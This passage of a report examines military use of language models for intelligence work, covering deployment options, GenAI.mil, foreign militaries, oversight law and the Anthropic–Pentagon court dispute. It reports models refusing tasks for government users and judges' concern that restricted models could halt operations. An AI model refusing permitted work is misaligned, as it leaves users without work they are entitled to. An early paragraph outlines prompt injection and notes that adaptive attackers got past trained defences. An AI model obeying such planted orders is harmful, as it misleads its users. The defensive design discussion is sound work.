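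A provenance record shows where a text first appeared, who published it, and which people or programs have translated or summarised it since. Robert Dover, writing for Centrum Balticum, calls for a testable log of every step in an assessment. In the bridge example, such a log might show that all four texts appeared after one post from a week-old account. But the origin can be forged. In NPR's test, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video impersonating the magazine. A claim can also be false when its origin is genuine, as with the Russian ministry's statement about Volnoye.

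A developer can reduce the harm from prompt injection by limiting what a compromised model can do. In one design, a model with no tools reads the untrusted documents and fills in fixed fields, such as a bridge's location and load limit. An ordinary program checks that the load limit is a number, then passes the fields to a second model, which can search and send messages but never sees the documents. This blocks most planted orders, but a false number still passes the check. The design is also hard to apply to summaries, which need free text. Training models to ignore planted instructions is less reliable. Dziemian and colleagues cite work in which attackers adapted their methods and easily got past defences that had reportedly stopped every attack.

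Comparing several models can expose an error that only one of them makes, and asking the same question in two languages can reveal a difference in attitude between the answers. But agreement between models is weak evidence if they draw on the same pages. All five models in the Demos study cited the same fake human rights group as a favourable source, and some attack strategies in the injection competition worked across several model families.

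Independent confirmation is the best protection, because the enemy then has to plant false evidence for more than one kind of collection. But confirmation takes time and can fail. An enemy who expects a drone over Darvesk can drive a dozen empty lorries across the bridge for the camera. The brigade would learn more by sending an engineer to measure the damage.

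## Where the models run and who uses them

If a brigade's staff use a language model that runs in a distant data centre, they lose it when the enemy jams their link to higher headquarters. They can keep working if the model runs on a computer in the command post, but that computer can hold only a much smaller model. Secrecy rules narrow the choice further, because an intercepted call must not leave a classified system.

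### Five places to run a model

| Where the model runs | Size of model | Data it may hold | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | The largest commercial models | Public material | The staff loses the model |
| Government cloud | Large commercial models, in approved versions | Sensitive but unclassified material | The staff loses the model |
| Classified network | Large models, if its data centres have enough processors | Material up to the network's level of secrecy | Units that are cut off lose the model |
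| Local server | Up to hundreds of billions of parameters, depending on the budget | Whatever the server's approval covers | It keeps working with the documents it has |
| Laptop or other field device | Roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters | Whatever the device's approval covers, allowing for the risk of capture | It keeps working with the documents it has |

The Pentagon grades cloud services by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest for sensitive unclassified material (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and Level 6 covers secret material. The brigade could put the news item about the lorries into a Level 5 system, but not the intercept. It would also have to be careful with its questions. Asking "Can 62-tonne tanks cross at Darvesk on Thursday?" would reveal the plan without quoting a secret report, and the system may log the question.

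Customers who rent a model must also choose where the provider processes their data. Johansson and Riihonen write that Microsoft's cloud lets customers choose a single region, a larger zone or anywhere in the world. In their view, an alliance such as NATO could either build a private cloud comparable in size to Microsoft's or rely on commercial data centres in the region. Both options depend on long-distance cables, and several undersea cables had broken shortly before they wrote.

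Large models can run without an internet connection. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. The model could read the agencies' files but did not learn from them. Keeping secret files out of training protects them, because a model can sometimes reproduce its training text word for word. If an army fine-tunes a model on secret reports, it has to treat the model as secret, and it cannot easily remove a single report from the model later. With document search, the reports stay in a separate index, where the army can delete them or limit who sees them.

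A local system that keeps working without a connection can still mislead its users. If it last copied the archive at six in the morning, its answers will leave out an eyewitness report from eight. Some systems might also switch from a large model to a small one when the connection fails. The small model's answers would look much the same but contain more errors, so the screen should show which model produced each answer and when the archive was last updated.

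### Why small tools run offline easily

The memory a model needs depends mainly on its number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

ConfliBERT, the conflict-text classifier, has 110 million parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up about 0.2 gigabytes of memory, which fits on almost any computer. A language model with a trillion parameters would need 2,000 gigabytes. Developers can round each parameter to 4 bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it would still need 500 gigabytes, far more memory than a laptop has. A 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits needs 7 gigabytes, plus space for the prompt.

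Small tools also do less computation. A tagger processes a text once and attaches labels, while a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Most small language models use all their parameters for each token, so the computer has to read the whole model from memory each time. A laptop graphics processor that reads 250 gigabytes a second can read a 4-gigabyte model about 60 times a second, which limits it to about 60 tokens a second. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them faster but doesn't reduce the memory they need.

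Microsoft supplies many of its text-analysis services as containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. When Johansson and Riihonen wrote, two of these still needed an internet connection: the medical tool and the tagger that learns a customer's own categories. An army would need that tagger to tag bridges and ferries. Johansson and Riihonen thought a military buyer might negotiate an offline version.

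### Open-weight models since 2025

In 2025, some language models could already run outside large data centres. Developers such as Meta offered open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, and the models that fit on a laptop have since become much more useful. Johansson and Riihonen's view that language models needed large data centres was therefore too broad, though it was true of the OpenAI models Microsoft rented out.

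FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, fine-tuned an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters on 1.6 million questions and answers that language models had written from military documents and websites. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the fine-tuned model for use on laptops and local servers. The table compares the fine-tuned model's errors with those of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, with both at the medium reasoning setting.

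| Test | Questions | EdgeRunner's errors compared with GPT-5's | Statistically clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | No |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | No |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | No |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Yes |

Across all three reasoning settings, EdgeRunner's model won three of the 12 comparisons, lost two and tied seven. FitzGerald and colleagues call this parity, but a tie on a small test is weak evidence that two models are equally good. The cyber test had only 142 questions, so even 39% more errors could be due to chance. One of the losses was on combat medicine at the high setting, where the figures imply that EdgeRunner's model made about 69% more errors than GPT-5.

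The tests also favour the fine-tuned model. Its developers created most of the questions with the same software that produced its training data, although they used different prompts, removed overlaps and had army officers check the results. The developers keep the questions and absolute scores secret, so readers cannot tell whether either model was good enough to use. Most importantly, the questions cover doctrine and procedures and do not test whether a model can translate an intercept or summarise three conflicting reports.

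*Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes a system that runs entirely on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. It leaves the models unchanged and adds document search over a Brazilian Air Force manual on identifying radars and other electronic targets. For each question, the language model receives the five best passages, at most about 3,800 words.

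The system answered eight of ten multiple-choice questions correctly in 7.1 minutes. Four Air Force image analysts, who could consult the manual, got the same score but took 26.5 minutes on average. With only ten questions, a system with a true accuracy from about 50% to 95% could plausibly score eight. The questions covered radio waves and antennas, not images, and none of the analysts used the system. Dantas and colleagues call the study a pilot and plan to compare analysts working with and without the system.

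*Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (2026) describes MATE, another offline system that searches a manual. Its code is public, so other air forces can build their own version. They would have to supply the manual themselves, because the one used in the evaluation is copyrighted.

Open-weight models have come closest to commercial ones on short, well-defined tasks. In Hilbig's tests, the best model that ran on a laptop nearly matched the best commercial one at classifying political texts. In the 2026 translation contest, however, the small TranslateGemma was far behind Gemini. A brigade that loses its connection would probably still sort reports well, but its translations would get worse, and it could no longer send recordings to a linguist at headquarters.

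### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil is the US Defense Department's website for commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and the department added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. A dispute over permitted uses kept Anthropic's Claude off the site. The department has approved ChatGPT for unclassified information that needs protection, at Impact Level 5. Its announcement lists planning, policy, logistics and administration as uses, but not intelligence analysis. OpenAI states that data from GenAI.mil stays in the government's environment and is not used to train its public or commercial models.

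*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, as telling a conference that the department will put leading commercial models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, warned at the same conference that neither the department nor industry had enough computing capacity, and wanted models of the right size for each task.

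The first users of GenAI.mil disagreed about its value. In DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), an infantry corporal described using it to draft his company's standing procedures, and said it covered points he had not thought of. A senior Army official called Gemini one of the best models the force had received. An Air Force leader refused to use the site until somebody explained which tasks it was for, and a defence official complained that it could do less than NIPRGPT, the tool it was replacing. Several people said they had received no training. The department offered free courses, but the article suggests that many users had not heard of them in the first week.

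One of these complaints, that Gemini added material from the web to its answers by default, matters particularly for intelligence work. The Department of War's launch announcement presented this as a way to make answers reliable and reduce hallucinations. A defence official told DefenseScoop that it was "catastrophic for accuracy" and that an average user would not know how to turn it off. The official overstates the case, because web pages can correct a model's outdated knowledge. But an adversary can plant false pages, and a staff that wants answers only from its own reports needs to know that the setting exists.

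Opinions were still divided in September 2026. One official told Vincent that he no longer accepted work from his team unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes with it what took four hours on government systems, which this official blamed on the systems' lack of connections to email and other software. The same official said it was impossible to build agents on GenAI.mil, but Harper reports that staff had created 100,000 there by April. The official may have lacked access to that feature or meant agents that can work in other programs.

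The Pentagon also asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates", according to contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). Johns and colleagues' test showed that refusals are a problem for staff with lawful questions about the use of force. The contract records do not show how the delivered model behaves.

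### What the user counts show

In June 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that 1.5 million of 3.5 million people, or 43%, were "using AI every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026). In September, Mazol said that 1.7 million of 3 million had used GenAI.mil, and that about half a million, or about 17% of the workforce, used it nearly every day. Mazol's account is more plausible, because MeriTalk describes the 1.7 million as the number of different people who had used the site at least once since it opened.

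A third figure fits neither account. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) takes the number in its title from a senior official, who gave it two days after Mazol had put the total since the launch at 1.7 million. Either Mazol's total was out of date or the two officials were counting different things.

These numbers don't show that the tools help. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every member of the department to use the site in their daily work, so high use partly reflects compliance with that order. The Department of War also claims that the tools have cut many tasks "from months to days", but it doesn't name the tasks or explain how it measured them. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one use, but writing a report faster is an improvement only if the report is still accurate. The department could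 test whether the tools help by comparing a few hundred tasks done with and without the site, counting the errors and measuring the time reviewers spend correcting them.

The intelligence agencies have published even less. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the cybersecurity chief at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, predicts that tasks now taking days or weeks will be done "much faster". The CIA has announced its first machine-written intelligence report but no measure of its quality.

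### China

Much of the public evidence about China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) comes from *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the American company Recorded Future. Haver examined PLA newspapers, research papers, patents, procurement records and contractors' claims, and concluded that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work.

Patents give the most detail. In October 2024 a research academy of Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, applied to patent a method for fine-tuning an open-weight Chinese model on five kinds of intelligence, including intercepts and reports from informants. Military specialists would check the training examples, and a separate index would supply the latest reports. Prompt templates would give the model a role, an instruction, context, data and an answer format. According to the application, the system could support every phase of the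 intelligence cycle. The academy received the patent in May 2025, but that does not show that anyone has built the system or that it works.

PLA institutes have filed narrower patent applications. One is for turning English websites into short news briefs in Chinese, and another is for combining large and small models to summarise open sources cheaply. The applications mention Chinese models and foreign ones, including Meta's Llama. Open weights let an army use foreign models, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that the army has already downloaded.

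Procurement records suggest that some units have moved beyond design. Haver found likely purchases for open-source intelligence and for tracking foreign science and technology. One contractor claimed to have supplied the PLA with an open-source intelligence model based on DeepSeek, though Haver warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek and one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Tenders are stronger evidence that units want these models than that they use them.

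Chinese military researchers have many of the same doubts as Western ones. In a June 2024 paper, a team that had adapted Llama for military open-source intelligence wrote that current models hallucinated too much for direct use in that field. An article in *PLA Daily*, the army's official newspaper, argued that models cannot replace fresh intelligence because their information is limited to their training data. Document search partly solves that problem. Other researchers pointed out that training models on state secrets is difficult, and that foreign agencies could plant fake technical documents.

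China's political controls may also introduce errors. Haver warns that a model built to follow Communist Party ideology could make assessments less objective. Researchers at a Chinese police university have the opposite worry, that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. In either case, an analyst could get a slanted answer about an adversary's intentions without noticing.

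### Israel, Ukraine, Europe and NATO

The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was training a model similar to ChatGPT on large numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. Their sources said that existing models handled formal written Arabic but not the spoken dialects. Training on real calls is a sensible way to fix that, but the model may have learned from the private conversations of people who were not suspected of anything. The reports did not establish whether the unit had put the model into service.

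The evidence on Ukraine is also limited. Wired reported in April 2022 that the American company Primer had adapted its software to transcribe and translate intercepted Russian radio messages and highlight the useful parts. That account came from the company and predates ChatGPT. Ukraine's government announced in late 2025 that it would base a national language model on Google's open-weight Gemma, but plans for a general government model don't show that the military uses one.

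European announcements are mostly about who controls the computers. In January 2026, the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement giving its forces access to models from the French company Mistral AI, on infrastructure under French control. In May 2025, the Bundeswehr's IT company, BWI, announced that it would run Google's cloud software in its own data centres, disconnected from the internet. The Munich experiment with deepCOM is better evidence about German intelligence work, though it was a test with students, not a system in service. British procurement records list a contract of about £240 million with Palantir from the end of 2025 for data analysis to support military decisions, but they do not show how much of that work involves language models.

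NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought a version of Maven for its operational command, and listed language models among the system's functions. NATO's research organisation has also set up groups on language models. Johansson and Riihonen describe one that follows commercial models and tests possible military uses, and an earlier one that stressed that models need to understand military jargon.

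Allies face a further problem because they do not share all their intelligence. Suppose an American system summarises the reports on the Darvesk bridge and cites an intercept that only Americans may read. An allied officer who receives the summary can see the citation but cannot open the intercept to discover that the speaker used an ambiguous word. The American staff would have to release at least that sentence of the intercept, or state in the summary that the word has two meanings.

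## Oversight and responsibility

Suppose the brigade is considering shelling a house across the river. A report in the archive reads "Fighters reportedly used the house by the bridge last week", but the model's summary reads "Fighters are using the house by the bridge". An officer approves the attack based on the summary, and a gun crew kills the family that has since moved back in. People made every decision, and the gun contained no AI. Most rules on military AI concern weapons that choose their own targets, so they would not apply.

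### Rules that cover weapons

The best-known American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It was issued in 2012, and the January 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It does not ban such weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve many of these weapons before development and again before use.

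The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, including functions that find possible targets and rank them for an operator. A program that summarises reports in a headquarters is not part of a weapon system, so the directive doesn't require anyone to review it, even if officers choose targets from its summaries. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and any waivers, but those reports are about weapons too.

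The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is an army or a contractor. A company that also sells its model to civilians must still meet the Act's requirements for that model. An army that uses such a model may therefore get better documentation, but the Act does not require the army to test the model on intercepts or label its output. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence.

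The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy covers decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It is not legally binding, but it asks states to test military AI for clearly defined uses, use methods that others can audit, and train users to avoid automation bias. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed a further declaration, but the United States and China did not.

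### What the law of armed conflict asks of a commander

The law of armed conflict applies to an attack whatever tools the staff used to plan it. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. In case of doubt, they must presume that a house is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its law of war manual also requires feasible precautions. Since a 2023 revision, the manual has required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

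The law does not require certainty, and when Britain ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, it stated that commanders have to decide on the information "reasonably available to them at the relevant time". If an officer can open the original report on a target with one click and the attack can wait ten minutes, it is hard to argue that reading the report was not feasible. If the software does not show its sources, or headquarters allows only two minutes per target, the officer who approves the attack may have no feasible way to check the report. The people who chose the software and set the pace would then bear much of the moral responsibility.

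Legal responsibility is hard to assign when an officer relies on a language model's wrong summary and orders an attack that kills civilians. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so an officer who honestly believed the summary has probably not committed one, although lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A state answers for violations by its armed forces, but if they took all feasible precautions there may have been no violation, and the victims' relatives could find that nobody is liable.

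Commanders have always relied on summaries written by other people, but they can ask a staff officer whether the source really said "are using", and can discipline an officer who was careless. A model's answer to that question would be another prediction, so somebody would still have to check the report. A model's knowledge of the law is no substitute for human oversight. Johns and colleagues' test suggested that models are better at knowing a rule than at weighing the values behind it.

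The protocol also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before using them. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers decision-support systems. A state can still review such a system, and has good reason to if the system will influence attacks.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, has called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict or explain. It has not called for a ban on decision-support systems, and accepts that they could help protect civilians by giving commanders better information about where civilians are. It says these systems should support human judgment without replacing it, because the law places its duties on people. It warns that speed, opaque outputs and automation bias can undermine that judgment, and wants users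 to have the time and knowledge to question the outputs.

### American and allied policy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's current AI strategy on 9 January 2026. It sets a goal of being able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. It states that moving too slowly carries greater risks than using models that do not fully do what people intend. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that the strategy also instructs officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Suppliers then cannot impose their own limits on use, so the remaining limits are the law and the department's own policies.

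Staff can test a new model in thirty days only if they already have test documents with correct answers. They still need to test a model that replaces a good one, because newer models are not always more faithful to their sources. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by about half, to 46 people, saying that it duplicated other work and slowed the delivery of weapons.

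In the defence authorisation law for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the department to set up an AI model assessment team by June 2026 and produce a common assessment framework by June 2027. At the current pace of releases, several generations of models could reach headquarters before that framework is due.

The intelligence agencies' rules apply more directly to these uses. ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, applies to an assessment whether a person or a model drafted it. ODNI's 2020 AI ethics framework calls for staff to document a system's purpose and limits, test it, record its versions and identify who is accountable at each stage. The framework consists mostly of questions, and people outside the agencies cannot see the answers.

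The Biden administration's framework of October 2024 went further, prohibiting agencies from issuing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. It also prohibited the use of AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. But President Trump ordered a review of Biden's AI policies in January 2025, so the framework's text is weak evidence of what agencies do now.

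Britain's JSP 936, a defence directive of November 2024, covers AI throughout the armed forces and their ministry, including systems that are not weapons. It requires each of the main defence organisations to have a senior officer responsible for AI, and it requires staff to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, include accountability, traceability and reliability, but each member decides how much testing is enough.

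### What working oversight would need

The table applies five requirements to the summary about the house and compares them with what governments have published.

| Requirement | For the summary about the house | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on the actual task and language | Several hundred real reports, including hearsay and dialect, with a count of lost words such as "reportedly" | A description of pre-deployment tests, without results |
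| Logs of prompts and sources | The question, model version, retrieved passages, answer and reader | Some details of monitoring, without audit findings |
| Labels on machine-written text | A mark that stays with the sentence when someone copies it into a briefing | The 2024 White House rule on warnings |
| Sampling of errors in use | Regular checks of random summaries, and of every sentence that justifies an attack, against their sources | No error rate in the CIA's or GenAI.mil's announcements |
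| A named person responsible | Somebody with the power to switch the system off | The British requirement for senior officers |

The fullest public account of testing comes from the legal dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The Northern District of California found that the department and cloud companies tested each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. They used prompts that mimicked real tasks and compared the answers with those of other models and people. This is the right kind of test, but outsiders cannot tell whether it covered dialects, conflicting reports or missing qualifications. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, which Anthropic could not see. Such a score may help detect misuse, but it does not show whether an answer was correct.

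Full logs would need little storage. Twenty 300-word passages for each question take up about 36 kilobytes, so 10,000 questions would add less than half a gigabyte a day. Secrecy is the bigger obstacle, because anyone who read a log of every question could learn what the staff doesn't know and what it is planning. The log therefore needs at least as much protection as the reports, but an inspector outside the chain of command must still be able to read it.

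"A named person" should mean more than the last officer to press a button. In the case of the house, the official who approved the software should answer for the missing tests, the analyst for not opening the report, and the commander for setting a pace that made checking impossible. The supplier should answer for any faults it concealed. If only the analyst is responsible, the others have little reason to fix the system.

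American civilian agencies have to publish lists of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Without revealing targets or sources, they could publish error rates by type of task, the share of outputs that reviewers reject, and the number of systems they have withdrawn.

### "A human decides" under time pressure

The US military has said that people made the final decisions in the war against Iran, but this does not show how long they had to make them. According to court filings that became public in June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven, with a government version of Grok, supported the use of more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours. That is an average of about one target every three minutes.

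The pace alone does not prove that the checks were poor. If two people spent half an hour on each target, the work would take 2,000 person-hours. About 42 people working 12-hour shifts could do that in four days, and a large headquarters can find that many. With only ten people, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. Planners may also have checked many fixed targets before the war. Public accounts of the filing do not give the number of reviewers or the time they spent, which would settle much of the question of whether the checks were adequate.

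+972 Magazine and Local Call reported in April 2024 that Israeli officers often spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that rate, one officer could approve 2,000 targets in about 11 hours. The Israeli army replied that its analysts had to examine each target independently and that the system was a database for cross-checking sources. Lavender reportedly ranked people by patterns in data and was not a language model, but officers could review a language model's summary just as briefly.

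The number of rejections also helps show whether review works. If reviewers approve all 2,000 targets, either the list had no errors or the reviewers missed them. A headquarters can find out which by planting a few known errors, such as a summary that omits the word "reportedly" from its source, and counting how many the reviewers catch. It would have to remove the planted cases before anyone could act on them. Kahn and colleagues' experiment with cadets similarly used deliberately wrong advice, and an operational version would show whether "a human decides" describes a real check.

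### Anthropic's two limits

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about who may restrict a military's use of a model. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Most of analysts' work with language models, such as translating intercepts or summarising foreign news, was therefore never in dispute.

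In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to negotiate over adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the department that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

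The Pentagon held that a supplier should not have a say in lawful operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Media reports in the court record, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises, connect this to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

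On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, though the Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March. A day later Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here", but they reached no agreement.

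The Pentagon then moved to other suppliers. Vincent reports that on 10 September Michael said the move was about 90% complete and that he expected to finish it that month. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, whichever company made it. This is a sound argument for using several suppliers, even if there had been no dispute.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the first designation and the wider bans. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the second. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United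 States Department of War*. The two courts also reached opposite results in their final rulings.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Result | Largely for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, 2–1 |
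| Reason for the designation | Retaliation for public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
| Anthropic's control over Claude | No access to a deployed model | Influence over each new version through training |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The government had dropped its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access a model in use, and accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still argued that it could not trust the company. Lin thought this distrust was hard to reconcile with the threat to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, Michael's friendly email, and later talks about government use of Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. She also said that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

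In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's majority relied on the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The majority accepted that the company meant well but held that the law does not require a bad motive. It added that the department would need new versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that overly restricted models might shut down and cause important operations to fail.

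Restrictions trained into a model can stop it from answering, but contract terms cannot. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms on the military. The only refusals that Lin's order describes came from the commercial version of Claude, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using instead of the government version. An unexpected refusal during an attack is still a problem for a military staff, whoever supplied the model. Testing can find many such refusals in advance, but not all.

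Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in Washington, argued that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the department's demands and risking a designation. Her concern has some force, because other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. The majority answered that Congress chose broad words and gave the judgment about risk to the secretary.

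On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the department's supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that contractors stop all business with the company.

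### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officials who answer to them should decide how the country fights, within the law. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". On this view, an officer should not have to call a supplier for permission during an attack.

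Anthropic accepts that the department makes military decisions. It argues that a developer knows how its own models fail and may decline to sell them for uses it considers unsafe. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting the company.

The Pentagon makes a strong case about who should command an operation, but it does not address the claim about reliability, because a model can be used lawfully and still be inaccurate. Anthropic is persuasive about what its model can do, but a contract is a weak safeguard for the public because the company can change its terms and the department can buy from a supplier that sets no such terms.

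Department policy is not a permanent safeguard either. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, discussed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on a Lawfare podcast in March. He said OpenAI might believe the department's guidelines on autonomous weapons protect it, while the department knows it can change them. Congress could put either of Anthropic's limits into law, which would bind the department whichever company's model it used.
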